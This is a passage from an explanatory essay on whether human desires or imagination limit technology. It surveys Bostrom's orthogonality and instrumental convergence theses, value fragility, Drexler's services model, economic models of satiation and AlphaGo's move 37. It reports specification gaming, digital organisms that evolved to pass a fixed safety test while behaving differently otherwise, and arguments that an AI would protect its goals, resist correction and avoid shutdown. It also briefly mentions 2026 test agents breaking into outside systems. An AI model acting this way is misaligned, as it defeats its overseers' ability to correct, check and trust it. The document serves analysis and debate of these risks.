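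Yudkowsky later gave up this view. Bostrom had already rejected it, arguing that a tendency to rebel in favour of some worthier goal would at most be a fact about human psychology. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could excel at all of these and use them only to calculate digits of pi or count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

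The obvious objection to Bostrom's thesis is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right and then want to do it. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire, so on his view the discovery alone would not motivate the mind. But Bostrom didn't want his thesis to depend on Hume. Even if a belief about what is right can sometimes move people by itself, a machine might have stronger desires that override it, or might be very intelligent without ever forming the belief.

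He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on any other day. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be extremely clever in acting on it, for example by moving his dental appointments to Tuesdays.

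There are minor exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis is plausible, but it is only about which minds are possible. It would still be true if every superintelligence ever built turned out to be kind. It does rule out relying on intelligence alone to supply good aims, or human ones. Anyone who argues that human desire limits technology still has to show that the aims will remain human.

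### Why a machine would protect its aims and improve its tools

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve nearly any final goal, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology and acquiring resources. He credited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering the idea, but disliked Omohundro's word "drives" because people fill in tax returns to avoid trouble without having a drive to do so.

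The argument that a machine would keep its goals supports step 2 of the track hypothesis. Suppose a machine wants only to calculate digits of pi and expects to calculate 10^20 of them. Someone offers to change its goal to counting sand. After the change, it would count an enormous amount of sand and be satisfied, but it would calculate almost no further digits. The machine judges the offer by its current goal, which gives sand no weight, so it refuses.

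Bostrom listed several exceptions. An agent might adopt the goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. Other agents might care what its goals were and give it a reason to change them. It might want to become a more compassionate agent. It might also drop part of a goal that took up a lot of storage and was very unlikely to matter.

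Humans change their goals too, sometimes knowingly. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it. So the argument gives a machine a reason to protect its goals but doesn't guarantee that it will. The argument also depends on the machine having definite final goals. A machine whose aims were as vague and mixed as most people's might let them drift.

The argument about technology is a stronger objection to the idea that desire sets the limit. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence that cared only about its home planet could still have a reason to collect resources from distant stars, because it could use them to build stronger defences around the planet and computers to work out better plans for it. Once it could build a spacecraft that made copies of itself, it would only have to build the first one. An old desire about a single planet could therefore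 lead to a fleet of self-copying spacecraft that nobody had ever wanted for its own sake.

Even a goal that sounds easy to satisfy might not stop the process. One of his examples was a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could repeatedly check that there were 32 and keep acquiring resources for further checks, as long as these had no drawback and no other action would serve its goal better.

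Suppose a machine scores a correct order as 1 and a wrong one as 0. It starts with a 1% chance of having made a mistake, and each check cuts that chance to a tenth. The first check adds 0.009 to its expected score, the second 0.0009 and the third 0.00009. If each check also subtracts 0.0001 from the score, the machine stops after two. Without that penalty, it never has a reason to stop. A small penalty can therefore make a machine with a modest goal behave modestly, but someone has to remember to include it and get its size about right.

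Bostrom also gave reasons why a superintelligence without rivals might leave some technologies undeveloped. It might have no use for them, or its values might forbid them. They might also require too many resources or risk helping someone to rebel. Nor would it have to invent weapons to keep up in an arms race. Its fixed values could therefore keep it from developing some technologies while leading it to advance others very far.

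The intermediate goals resemble Arthur Samuel's "subsidiary intentions", the smaller aims that a machine derives from its programmer's main one. Samuel thought these ultimately belonged to the programmer, which is harder to accept when the machine determines on its own that it needs another star.

### When the stated goal is not the intended one

In 1998 Bostrom treated unintended values as the result of a serious mistake. He wrote that a superintelligence might have no goal except turning the universe into park benches, but that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build such a system. By 2012, however, he thought it was probably technically easier to build a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare.

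Yudkowsky was largely responsible for the argument that it is easy. According to his thesis of the *complexity of value*, what people care about has many parts and no short formula captures it. He also argued that value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part could ruin the result. In his best-known example, a superintelligence with every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition, might find the single best experience and produce it over and over.

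A small calculation shows why one omission could matter so much. Suppose a superintelligence can spend its resources on two kinds of experience. All its resources would earn 11 points if spent on the first kind or 10 if spent on the second. If repetition doesn't reduce the score, it does best by spending everything on the first. Now suppose repetition does reduce the score, so that a share x of the resources earns only 11√x on the first kind, and the rest earns 10√(1 − x) on the second. The best choice of x satisfies

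x / (1 − x) = 11² / 10²

which gives x ≈ 0.55. The superintelligence now spends 55% on the first kind and 45% on the second. It likes the same two things in both cases, but one future is monotonous and the other is mixed. So people could want the same things forever and still face very different outcomes, depending on how someone had written those wants down.

The complexity thesis explains why a short goal would probably omit something. A related problem, which Yudkowsky called an *unforeseen maximum*, arises when someone thinks of several good ways to score highly on a goal but misses a bad way that scores higher.

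In 2009 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested rewarding an AI for finding ways to describe its observations more briefly. This could encourage science, since a good law of nature replaces a huge table of measurements with one line. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could earn more by building a box that encrypts extremely regular data and later reveals the key. A million encrypted zeros look random, so the AI must store about a million bits. Once it has the key, it can describe the whole sequence in perhaps a few thousand bits, and it earns an enormous reward for discovering what was in its own box.

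That example is hypothetical, but simple systems have done similar things. In December 2016 OpenAI described an agent it had trained to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. Human players generally understand that the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI rewarded the agent for points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race. On average it scored about 20% higher than human players.

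Nobody at OpenAI intended the boat to go round in circles, so if the premise that technology does only what someone intends is about results, the agent is a counterexample. The agent still did only what its training rewarded. The harm was trivial, and anyone watching the screen could see that something had gone wrong, whereas Wiener had worried about failures that people would notice too late.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, which Joel Lehman and many colleagues published in 2018, collects similar stories from researchers who evolve computer programs or simulated creatures. In one, Charles Ofria worked with small programs that copied themselves and sometimes mutated. He wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent.

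The programs kept getting faster anyway. Ofria eventually noticed that the test always used the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When he made the test inputs vary as they did in the normal environment, the programs evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time. A program that performed one half the time had an even chance of passing the test. He finally succeeded by tracking copying speed down each family line and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

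The programs that happened to pass the test left more copies, though none of the programs understood it or wanted to survive. They still defeated Ofria's purpose, and did so again after he noticed the problem.

In another story from the collection, Antoine Cully and his colleagues wanted a six-legged robot to have many ways of walking, so that it could switch to another if a leg broke. They used MAP-Elites, which keeps the best solution of each kind, and sorted the gaits by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. One kind required that no foot ever touch the ground. The researchers assumed that this was impossible, but the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and crawled on its elbows.

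Here the researchers had stated a goal without being able to imagine how a robot could meet it, as OpenAI had with the boat, but this time they were pleased with the answer. A search that goes beyond its designers' imagination can therefore produce inventions as well as failures, and the designers may not know which they have until they examine the result.

These stories don't show how often evolved programs behave unexpectedly, because researchers tend to remember and share the surprising cases rather than the programs that did what everyone expected.

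### Doubts about fragile values

Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, rejected most of this reasoning. He complained that Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask people to accept a long chain of unlikely events that ends in human extinction, where each step sounds only slightly fantastic. The steps include the claims that human values are fragile and that an AI could rapidly improve itself and no one could stop it.

An argument that depends on many assumptions is weaker than it seems. If it needs four independent assumptions and each has a 50% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. At 80% each, it is 41%. But the assumptions in this case aren't independent, and they support a conclusion about extinction. Showing that machines can produce outcomes nobody intended requires far less, and the example of a burning motorboat is enough.

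Özkural also asked how people could depend on human values at all if they are so fragile. The answer is probably that the fragile thing is a machine's copy of them. If a person has a slightly wrong idea of what matters, other people argue with them, or the results make them think again. A superintelligence that was good at protecting its goals might resist correction. His question has more force against the assumption that there is a single set of human values to copy. He thought that human preferences contradict one another wildly, and he doubted that anyone was fit to choose whose preferences a machine should learn. (Yudkowsky's suggested remedy drew on what people would want after further reflection.)

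Özkural also thought that greater intelligence should help a machine learn about ethics. The machine would very likely know more about ethics, but the orthogonality thesis is about whether it would care. A fraudster, for example, may understand honesty extremely well without caring about it. Özkural wasn't relying on intelligence alone, since he expected designers to program good goals and constraints into machines.

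Özkural considered universal goals that might replace human-centred ones, such as spreading life and culture or maximising intelligence. He found that some seemingly benevolent goals could be dangerous, which is roughly what Yudkowsky would predict. Özkural's preferred solution was to avoid giving machines full autonomy. For instance, a question-answering system that learns whether mushrooms are poisonous has no goal except to give the right answer. If he is right that AI need not be an agent, the track hypothesis may not apply, because there would be no superintelligence with values of its own to carry out.

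### Whether people would build machines with aims

In *Three arguments against the singularity* (2011), the British science fiction writer Charles Stross thought people would have good reasons not to build machines with humanlike minds. He argued that human intelligence evolved to help a particular kind of primate survive, and that much of it would be useless to a machine or its owner. People who pay for a machine want it to work, so he expected them to leave out the need for sleep, laziness and emotional instability. They would also leave out any motivations of its own, since he, for example, didn't want a self-driving car that argued about where to go.

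He expected machines that understand hints and respond to people's needs, with "the intelligence of the serving hand rather than the commanding brain". To make this safer, he borrowed the novelist Karl Schroeder's idea that a machine's sense of self might be directed at the person it serves, so that it experienced that person's needs as its own. It would then be no more likely to turn on its owner deliberately than people are to shoot themselves.

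This is a good argument that most buyers would prefer an obedient machine. It is a version of the desire limit, since it predicts that a technology won't exist because people won't want it. It also has the weakness that Bernal's restless minority exposed: a few people who want a different kind of machine may be enough. A reader called Simon made this point in a comment beneath the essay, writing that he could name half a dozen people, including himself, who would build such a machine tomorrow if they could.

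Companies have also wanted to build machines that act on their own for long periods, because these need less supervision. In 2026, some of these machines broke into outside computer systems during tests. Stross might reply that a machine can act for a long time without motives. That may be true, but the boat had no motives either, at least in any ordinary sense, and it still failed to do what people wanted. Even if people leave out the annoying parts of a human mind, they still have to specify what the machine should do.

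His serving machines wouldn't support the imagination limit either, because a machine that can take hints can work out what its owner needs without detailed instructions, and might meet that need in a way the owner had never thought of.

### Superintelligence as a set of services

Stross doubted that human-level AI would arrive. The engineer Eric Drexler accepted that AI would become extremely capable but disputed what form it would take. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pointed out that people who study superintelligence usually picture a single mind pursuing its goals, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He started instead from how people produce AI systems and what they use them for.

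His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), outline the argument. AI systems come from research and development, and they perform tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, so AI could automate it. Automated research would improve the technology that does the research, eventually leading to AI services that can do practically anything people do, and more. The system as a whole would be general because it could develop a new service whenever someone needed one, without any single part needing general aims.

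In *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the example of a superintelligent version of Google Translate. It might handle hundreds of languages and complicated puns better than any human translator, but it would still be a translation app, with no wish to take over the world or even to become better at translating.

This would make the track hypothesis fail at step 2. Without a central mind that has final goals, nothing would protect those goals or push the world towards a preferred end state. It would also weaken the case for instrumental convergence, which applies to agents with goals that extend into the future. A translation service, for example, has no such goals, so it gains nothing from continuing to exist after it finishes a page.

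Drexler's model best supports the idea that human desire sets the limit, because its services act only when customers request them. It gives much less support to the idea that human imagination does, because customers would only need to describe a problem. Automated research could then look for solutions that no human had pictured, as the search did when it found the robot that walked on its elbows.

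Drexler did not rule out agents. In a passage quoted in EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he describes them as one kind of product that provides services, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress". But people may want agents even if progress doesn't require them. A customer who wants to be richer may find it tedious to order each service separately and prefer one agent that looks for opportunities and pursues them. If the services are as capable as Drexler expects, they could build such an agent, and an open-ended aim such as making money would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off.

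In 2023 Drexler judged that his general model fitted current AI quite well, though he hadn't anticipated the form language models would take. People now use the same language models to translate a page and to run agents that work through long tasks. The existence of such agents doesn't show that one could ever become powerful enough to determine the world's course, and an agent with many capable rivals probably couldn't.

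If none did, nobody's values would fix the future at a single moment. Millions of customers would keep placing orders, and what technology achieved would depend partly on whether they kept wanting the same things.

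## Whether human desires would stay the same, 1998 to the present

"Wanting the same things" can mean at least three different things. A woman who loves music might want the same objects, such as the twenty songs she has always played. She might keep the same underlying value, a love of music that moves her, and constantly want new songs because of it. Or she might keep only the same capacity to value, meaning the range of things she can perceive, understand and care about. That capacity could stay the same if she moved from folk songs to opera, but it would change if she acquired a bat's hearing.

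The things people want change over time, since nobody in 1800 wanted a phone charger. Anyone who thinks fixed desires will limit technology must therefore mean that people's underlying values, or their capacity to value, will stay the same, and that this will be enough to limit technology.

### Running out of things to want

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that a person whose character never changed would eventually run out of reasons to live. His essay "The Makropulos Case" uses the example of Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. She is 342 years old, and an elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three centuries. She has become bored and cold, and she finally refuses to take the elixir again and dies.

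Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Some assume that a person will be alive, as when someone who expects to be around on Tuesday would rather not have toothache then. Others, such as wanting to finish a symphony, give a person a reason to stay alive. He called these *categorical desires* and thought a fixed character could support only a limited number of them. If Elina's character changed enough to give her new ones, it was unclear why she should look forward to that later life as her own.

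The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in 1994 that people can enjoy some pleasures repeatedly, including good food and music, if they space them out. Elina is also an odd test case, because she had to hide her age and outlived nearly everyone she knew.

If Williams is right, people who cannot change will eventually lose interest in new technology along with everything else. But this might take a long time, and boredom often starts as a desire for something different, which could lead people with good laboratories to develop a good deal of new technology.

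The journalist Annalee Newitz made a different complaint in 2010, in Gizmodo's *Why the Singularity isn’t going to happen*. Newitz had met an enthusiast who claimed that eating potato chips after the singularity would bring sublime ecstasy. Newitz thought people who expected "turbo versions of everything we love" had failed to imagine how technology changes society. Penicillin cured diseases that had killed people for centuries, but then bacteria evolved resistance to it. Industrial machinery made people richer but also filled Manchester with smoke. Newitz concluded that such technologies change the world so much that people no longer want what their ancestors wanted.

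Newitz was criticising people who assume that desires stay the same. But the examples fit a change in what people want better than a change in their values. A doctor looking for a treatment for resistant bacteria wants something that no doctor wanted in 1930, but she wants it for the same reason, to keep her patients alive. People with the same values can keep wanting new things because each solution creates problems that nobody had before.

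In *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009), the neuroscientist Ed Boyden worried that people might stop making demands at all. He pointed out that an intelligent being also needs motivation. A very advanced mind might calculate that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that building a better mind is pointless, and play video games. Or it might see too many possible actions to choose between them. Things that imitate what people want can also hijack their motivations, as happens to tens of millions of Americans with addictions.

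A *fixed point* is a value that a process leaves unchanged. Suppose people spend 40 hours a week inventing things, and each year better entertainment halves that time while a sense of duty adds back 2 hours. The hours fall to 22, then 13, then 8.5, and approach 4. At 4 hours, the 2 hours lost equal the 2 added, so the total stays the same. Boyden's "societal fixed point" is such a state, perhaps with many people watching videos forever. He considered it the opposite of a singularity, in which each round of invention makes the next one bigger.

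Boyden offered this as a danger to design against, not as a forecast. The danger is real, but a few people who dislike videos may keep inventing, like the restless minority Bernal imagined. Boyden's route to the fixed point also involves making technology increasingly absorbing. A society that kept improving its entertainment would be stuck in one sense, but it would still be making rapid progress in computing and neuroscience.

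### Whether novelty runs out

In 1998, Vinge wrote that he would have to become something much greater to live for a million years. He was answering the writer Damien Broderick, who was amazed that anyone objected to endlessly extended and revised lives. Vinge agreed with Broderick and had no objection to changing. In Williams's terms, he accepted that his character would have to change. But he thought immortality raised many of the same problems as greater intelligence, and that it was "not quite what it might have seemed".

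Yudkowsky (2002), in *Singularity Fun Theory*, tried to show that people who changed in this way need never be bored. His argument has four main steps:

1. Solving a new and complicated problem is fun, especially if the problem has parts that are themselves problems.
2. A more intelligent mind gets bored with old problems sooner, because it sees that many of them are really the same.
3. But greater intelligence also brings new problems within reach, and there are more of these than it has lost.
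4. So a mind that keeps growing, and that stays emotionally involved, can go on having fun without limit.

His example was the Rubik's Cube. Solving one for the first time is a deep problem, but solving it for the hundredth time is only relaxing. A human might see a four-dimensional version as a completely new problem, while a more intelligent mind might recognize it as one it had already solved. That mind would need harder puzzles, just as humans need harder ones than apes do.

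Step 3 is the important one. The number of possible problems doubles with each binary digit added to the description. Suppose a mind can cope with problems that take 30 digits to describe, of which there are about a billion. A more intelligent mind treats every thousand problems as one but can cope with 50 digits, so it has about 1.1 trillion different problems to enjoy, roughly a thousand times as many. If it could cope with only 35 digits, it would have about 34 million and would get bored more easily than the less intelligent mind.

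So the result depends on whether the range of problems a mind can handle grows faster than its ability to recognize them as the same problem. Yudkowsky admitted he could not prove it does, and his evidence was a single case, the step from apes to humans. Counting descriptions also exaggerates the supply of fun, because nearly all long descriptions are as dull as random strings of words. Still, mathematicians have so far found that answering old questions gives them more new ones, and nobody has given a good reason why this should stop soon.

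Yudkowsky thought food was much less promising because people would eventually run out of meals worth trying, even though they can combine tastes, smells and textures in an enormous number of ways. He also dismissed the idea of eating a million bags of potato chips in a virtual world without gaining weight, for much the same reason as Newitz. He suggested attaching the kind of pleasure people get from eating to an endless supply of problems, with rewards for solving each part as well as the whole.

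Other desires are a problem because a safe world would give people no occasion to act on them. People want to help those they love, but they cannot rescue anyone if nobody is ever in danger. Yudkowsky suggested complicated social games in which a loved one badly wanted something and could get it only with help. To care enough, the loved one might have to remain capable of some unhappiness. He was unsure whether people should keep unhappiness for this purpose, and he did not mind if emotions tied to personal danger disappeared.

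He later replaced the essay with a longer series of posts, the Fun Theory Sequence. The 2002 version already allowed the objects of desire, and the mind's capacity to value things, to change without limit, but it kept the enjoyment of novelty and discovery fixed. Watts's wisher, who asked his jinni for a surprise, had a similar desire. If people's most durable desire is for things they haven't encountered before, keeping that desire won't stop technology from advancing. It might not advance technology very far either, since a person with a pencil can spend decades on new mathematics, but a mind that has to keep growing will eventually need better hardware.

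### Values in experiences nobody has had

Nick Bostrom argued in "Transhumanist Values", an essay he first wrote in 2003, that people might already value things they cannot imagine. He used a theory that the philosopher David Lewis had published in 1989. On Lewis's theory, roughly, something is a value for a person if they would want to want it when fully acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. The argument then goes like this:

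1. Something is a value for a person if they would want to want it under those conditions.
2. Human brains cannot become fully acquainted with some possible experiences and ways of living.
3. If people could become acquainted with them, they might want to want some of them.
4. So some of people's present values may lie in things that no human can now imagine.

A boy who has never heard music can't say he wants to hear a string quartet. If he would love quartets once he knew them, it seems reasonable to say that his values already favoured them and he only lacked the knowledge. The same goes for people who have never thought of an ice-proof wing and want one as soon as they see it.

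The argument is harder to apply when becoming acquainted with something requires a different brain. If surgeons had to rebuild half of a woman's brain before she could appreciate a new art form, and she loved it afterwards, it would be unclear whether she had discovered one of her values or the surgeons had given her a new one. A drug could also acquaint people with its effects and make them crave it at the same time. Lewis's theory deals with many such cases, because an addict may crave heroin and still wish he didn't, but it would not deal with a drug that also made people glad to crave it.

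To use Lewis's theory here, Bostrom would need a way to tell learning from alteration, but there may be no sharp line between them, since much of what we call learning alters what people enjoy. Step 3 is also only a possibility, and nobody can give an example. Wolpert had the same difficulty when he looked for something inconceivable. As far as anyone knows, the unfamiliar experiences could be mostly dull or horrible.

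Even so, the argument separates the limit set by imagination from the limit set by desire. If Bostrom is right, a superintelligence could serve exactly the values people have now and still produce a world beyond anything they could picture. Human desire would still set a limit, but nobody could say where. However, people would first have to discover the experiences they would value, and they don't do research to satisfy values they don't know they have.

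In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had become more like the people they wish to be, and should act where their answers agreed. He called this aim *coherent extrapolated volition*. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it holds the diamond he wants. The diamond is in box B, so Yudkowsky says that Fred's volition is for box B even though his decision is for box A.

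Fred's case is easy because he would agree at once if someone opened both boxes. Yudkowsky recognised that other cases would be less comfortable, and used the word "distance" for how far an extrapolated wish lies from anything the present person would accept or even understand. Extrapolated wishes might also differ between people, or depend on the order in which people learned things, which would leave the superintelligence with little to act on. The proposal assumes that present people are the right starting point, but allows that their desires may change over a thousand years.

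The philosopher L. A. Paul gave a reason why people might sensibly refuse to find out. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she imagined someone who has one chance to become a vampire. All his friends have done it and say they love it. But he can't know what it is like until he does it, and doing so would also change what he cares about.

Suppose a man deciding whether to become a vampire rates a human life at 8 out of 10 and a vampire's life at 2. As a vampire, he would rate a human life at 1 and a vampire's at 9. He should stay human by his present preferences and change by his later ones, so either choice will look right to him once he has made it. His vampire friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the question, because they formed it after they changed.

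Paul suggested that people can still choose such an experience to discover what it is like, whether or not they will enjoy it. Someone who strongly wants to discover might therefore accept a mind that could enjoy things they can't now imagine, while someone strongly attached to their present life might refuse, and neither would be making a mistake. If enough people refused, what humans are able to value would stay about the same, though probably not for everyone.

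### Editing desires

So far people have had little control over what they want. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, counted this among the constraints that keep people human. He noted that jokes, gossip, music, mourning and many other activities have lasted in human societies everywhere, though their forms change, as when stories moved from the campfire to television. He feared that once people could edit their desires, the activities themselves would disappear.

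Russell would have answered that people decide how to use such a technology according to the desires they already have. A woman who cares about her work would refuse an operation that made her permanently content to do nothing. Sotala replies that she could move toward that state gradually. After a bad day, she might edit her brain to feel slightly better all the time, and the next edit would then seem less alarming. If each edit made her care 5% less about her work, after 50 edits she would care roughly 8% as much as she did at first. She might accept every edit even though she would have refused the whole series at the start.

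Bostrom's argument that agents protect their goals would apply to a person only if she looked far enough ahead to see how her choices might change what she wants. People often don't. For example, some start smoking at parties without expecting to become addicted.

Sotala also argued that minds might shed humour, friendship and art once these stopped helping them to compete, and drew an analogy with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA, a molecule that carries genes, into a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a new dish. The strands no longer had to make a protein coat, and shorter ones copied themselves faster. After 74 generations, they had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220.

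These two dangers would affect technology very differently. People who had edited themselves into permanent contentment would do almost nothing. If they faced no competition, technology would stall much as Boyden feared. Otherwise, ambitious minds would replace them, and technology would probably advance quickly to serve desires that few people today would share. Sotala's essay is not strong evidence that either will happen, because only copying matters in a dish of RNA, whereas human societies reward many other things. But it shows why the long survival of human desires is a poor guide to a period in which people can change them.

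### What more consumption is worth

Economists have a simpler way to describe satiation. They use a *utility function*, a formula for how much good a given amount of consumption does someone. The economist Charles Jones used one in a study of whether faster growth from AI would justify a risk of human extinction. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considered several versions, one of which comes to

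u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where c is a person's consumption, and 1 is the average American's consumption today. Utility is now 6, and even infinite consumption could only raise it to 7. Raising consumption from 1 to 10 brings utility to 6.9, which secures 90% of all the gain still possible. Going from 10 to 100 adds another 9%, and everything beyond that is worth the last 1%.

The number 7 makes a year of life worth six years' consumption, in line with Jones's figures of about $250,000 for a year of life and $40,000 for a year's consumption. Jones had less evidence for the shape of the curve. Another common formula uses the logarithm of consumption, so each tenfold increase in consumption is worth as much as the one before, and there is no ceiling.

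The choice between these curves greatly affects how much risk is worth taking. Jones supposed that AI would raise consumption by 10% a year but carry a 1% annual risk of extinction. With the logarithm, people should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With the formula above, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a risk of about 4%.

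But under this formula, people never stop wanting more. Utility keeps rising with consumption, however slowly, so someone with a million times today's consumption would still take a little more if it were free. If machines did all the work, even a very weak desire for more might be enough to keep them working.

Jones emphasised that the ceiling does not apply to longer life. If we add up the years, an 80-year life at today's consumption is worth 80 × 6, or 480. Infinite consumption would raise this to 560, while another 80 years at today's consumption would raise it to 960. So people who had nearly everything they could buy might still want much better medicine, at least until they tired of living, as Elina Makropulos did.

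### Whether new goods raise the ceiling

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell argues that the ceiling on how much better off goods can make people applies to a fixed list of goods, and that people keep adding to the list. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that more horses made people better off, but only up to a limit. Trammell thinks a middle-class American today is better off than anyone could be with unlimited horses and nothing else. To exclude the effects of status, he compares people in the middle of each society rather than a modern American with Genghis Khan.

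In a simple case of his model, x units of a good give 1 − 1/x units of utility, or none if x is below 1. Ten units of one good give 0.9, and no amount of that good can give more than 1. Splitting the same ten units evenly between two goods gives 0.8 for each, or 1.6 in total, which is more than an infinite amount of one good would give.

Only goods that do something really different have this effect. Trammell gave the example of a loaf twice the usual size, which gives people nothing that two ordinary loaves would not. In the abstract of a 2023 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he concludes that growth models usually understate how much growth improves people's lives because they handle new products badly. He also concludes that they overstate how much growth will lead people to give up consumption for other things, as Keynes expected them to do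 once they had satisfied their absolute needs.

The horse society is an appeal to intuition, though a persuasive one. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, looked for evidence in what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. People who have more to live for should pay more, but so should people who are simply rich enough not to miss the money. Interest rates help to separate these effects, because they indicate how quickly an extra dollar is losing its value to people. Their formula is

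growth in lifetime utility = growth in the value of a life + ρ − i

Here the value of a life is the rate at which people trade money for small reductions in risk, ρ is the rate at which they discount the future, and i is the interest rate. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, the value of a life grew 6.0% a year, ρ was 1%, and i was 4.7%. Lifetime utility therefore grew 6.0% + 1% − 4.7%, or 2.3% a year, which made it about seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. Another way of estimating the value of a life makes it five times as high. The usual method, which puts consumption into a fixed formula with a ceiling on utility, makes it about twice as high. Trammell and Jones suggest that new and better goods have raised the ceiling.

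They call these results preliminary, and the results depend heavily on the interest rate. A rate one percentage point lower would turn the sevenfold rise into a sixteenfold one, and a rate one point higher would cut it to threefold. By the same estimates, lifetime utility fell by about 0.5% a year after 1980, even as people gained home computers, the internet and smartphones. Either the estimates are badly off or those products raised the ceiling less than their inventors think. The method also counts longer lives and changes in taste, so it can't show whether people found new ways to satisfy old desires or acquired new ones.

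Trammell (2025), considering advanced AI in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth*, guessed that there is a limit to how much today's goods can benefit people, that future goods could take people above it, and that new goods have done this many times before. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of the *Canterbury Tales*. Anyone can now open as many free copies as they like, but people still spend money on new books.

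Slow economic growth is therefore weak evidence that people have all they want. In one of his examples, food production grows by 5% a year, and then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows by only 1%. As people get their fill of food, they spend a growing share of their money on quartets. Measured growth, which weights each good by its share of spending, falls towards 1%, even though everyone has as much food as before and also has music.

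Trammell writes that he has "no idea" how much people would care about variety compared with quantity once machines can make almost everything. He also thinks there is about a one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts or "the human touch", will hold measured growth back permanently. Technology might be unable to supply more of these things, however much people want them.

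In a comment on the 2025 post, Jess Riedel argued that the slowdown in Trammell's example comes from the shape of the utility function and has little to do with new goods or automation. He expected rapid growth until physical limits stopped it, as long as some people wanted to build planet-sized computers or explore the Andromeda galaxy. Bernal's restless minority would also sustain this growth if it controlled enough resources.

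Other economists assume that wants have no limit. *AI and the Economy* (2026) calls them "virtually unlimited" and treats scarcity as the result. This assumption is a reasonable starting point for a theory of scarcity, but it isn't evidence about what people would want if they had a thousand times as much. The opposite assumption, that all the kinds of goods that matter already exist, is no better. In *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, Romer (1993) partly blamed its persistence on a "deep philosophical resistance" to the idea that genuinely new things can happen.

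New goods can also create the desires they satisfy. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that measures based on what people would pay, or accept as compensation, don't show whether their preferences have adapted to circumstances or been manipulated. If an AI system persuades a man to want a product and then sells it to him, his willingness to pay shows that his desires weren't limiting the technology, but not that he is better off.

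In Trammell's model, people can keep benefiting from new goods without changing their underlying values, because the same formula covers goods that exist and goods that nobody has invented. But the model sets no limit on how many kinds of goods a person can enjoy, and people's time is finite. Someone awake for 16 hours a day could spend 96 minutes on each of ten activities, but less than a minute on each of a thousand. People can keep replacing old pleasures with better ones, but an unchanged brain can probably enjoy only so much in a day, however good the pleasures are.

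The claim that desire limits technology is therefore most plausible if it means that people's capacity to value things doesn't change. Even then, that capacity limits how much people can benefit from technology more directly than what they will build. Someone whose day is already full might still want a cure for a rare disease, or a telescope to answer a single question. People could also raise the limit by living longer or altering their minds, if they were willing to make the kind of choice Paul describes.

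## Machine results and actions that people had not foreseen, 2016 to 2026

Since 2016, machines have reached some results in ways that experts did not expect, and have sometimes done things that nobody asked for. What each case shows about human limits depends on who set the goal, who found the means and whether people could recognise the result.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 361 points, and each tries to control more of the board. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Players had learned to stay closer to the edge in that kind of position, and one commentator at first thought the move was a mistake.

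DeepMind trained part of AlphaGo to predict human moves, using records of games between strong players. According to DeepMind, this part estimated the chance that a human would play move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. With 36 stones already on the board, about 325 points were free, so someone placing a stone at random would have had about a 1 in 325 chance of choosing the same point. By the program's estimate, a strong player was about thirty times less likely to play the move than someone choosing at random. Expertise seems to have narrowed people's guesses, as it could in the example of the ice-proof coating.

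AlphaGo went beyond human habits because it had also played a huge number of games against itself and learned from the results. It won this game and the match, four games to one.

AlphaGo found its own way to achieve a goal that people had set, and anyone who knew the rules of Go could see who had won. Move 37 itself was harder to judge, because a player can make bad moves and still win. Professionals came to admire the move after studying it.

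But the odds measured what people usually play, and people can think of moves they rarely play. Lee won the fourth game with the help of a brilliant 78th move, and DeepMind said AlphaGo had also put the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000.

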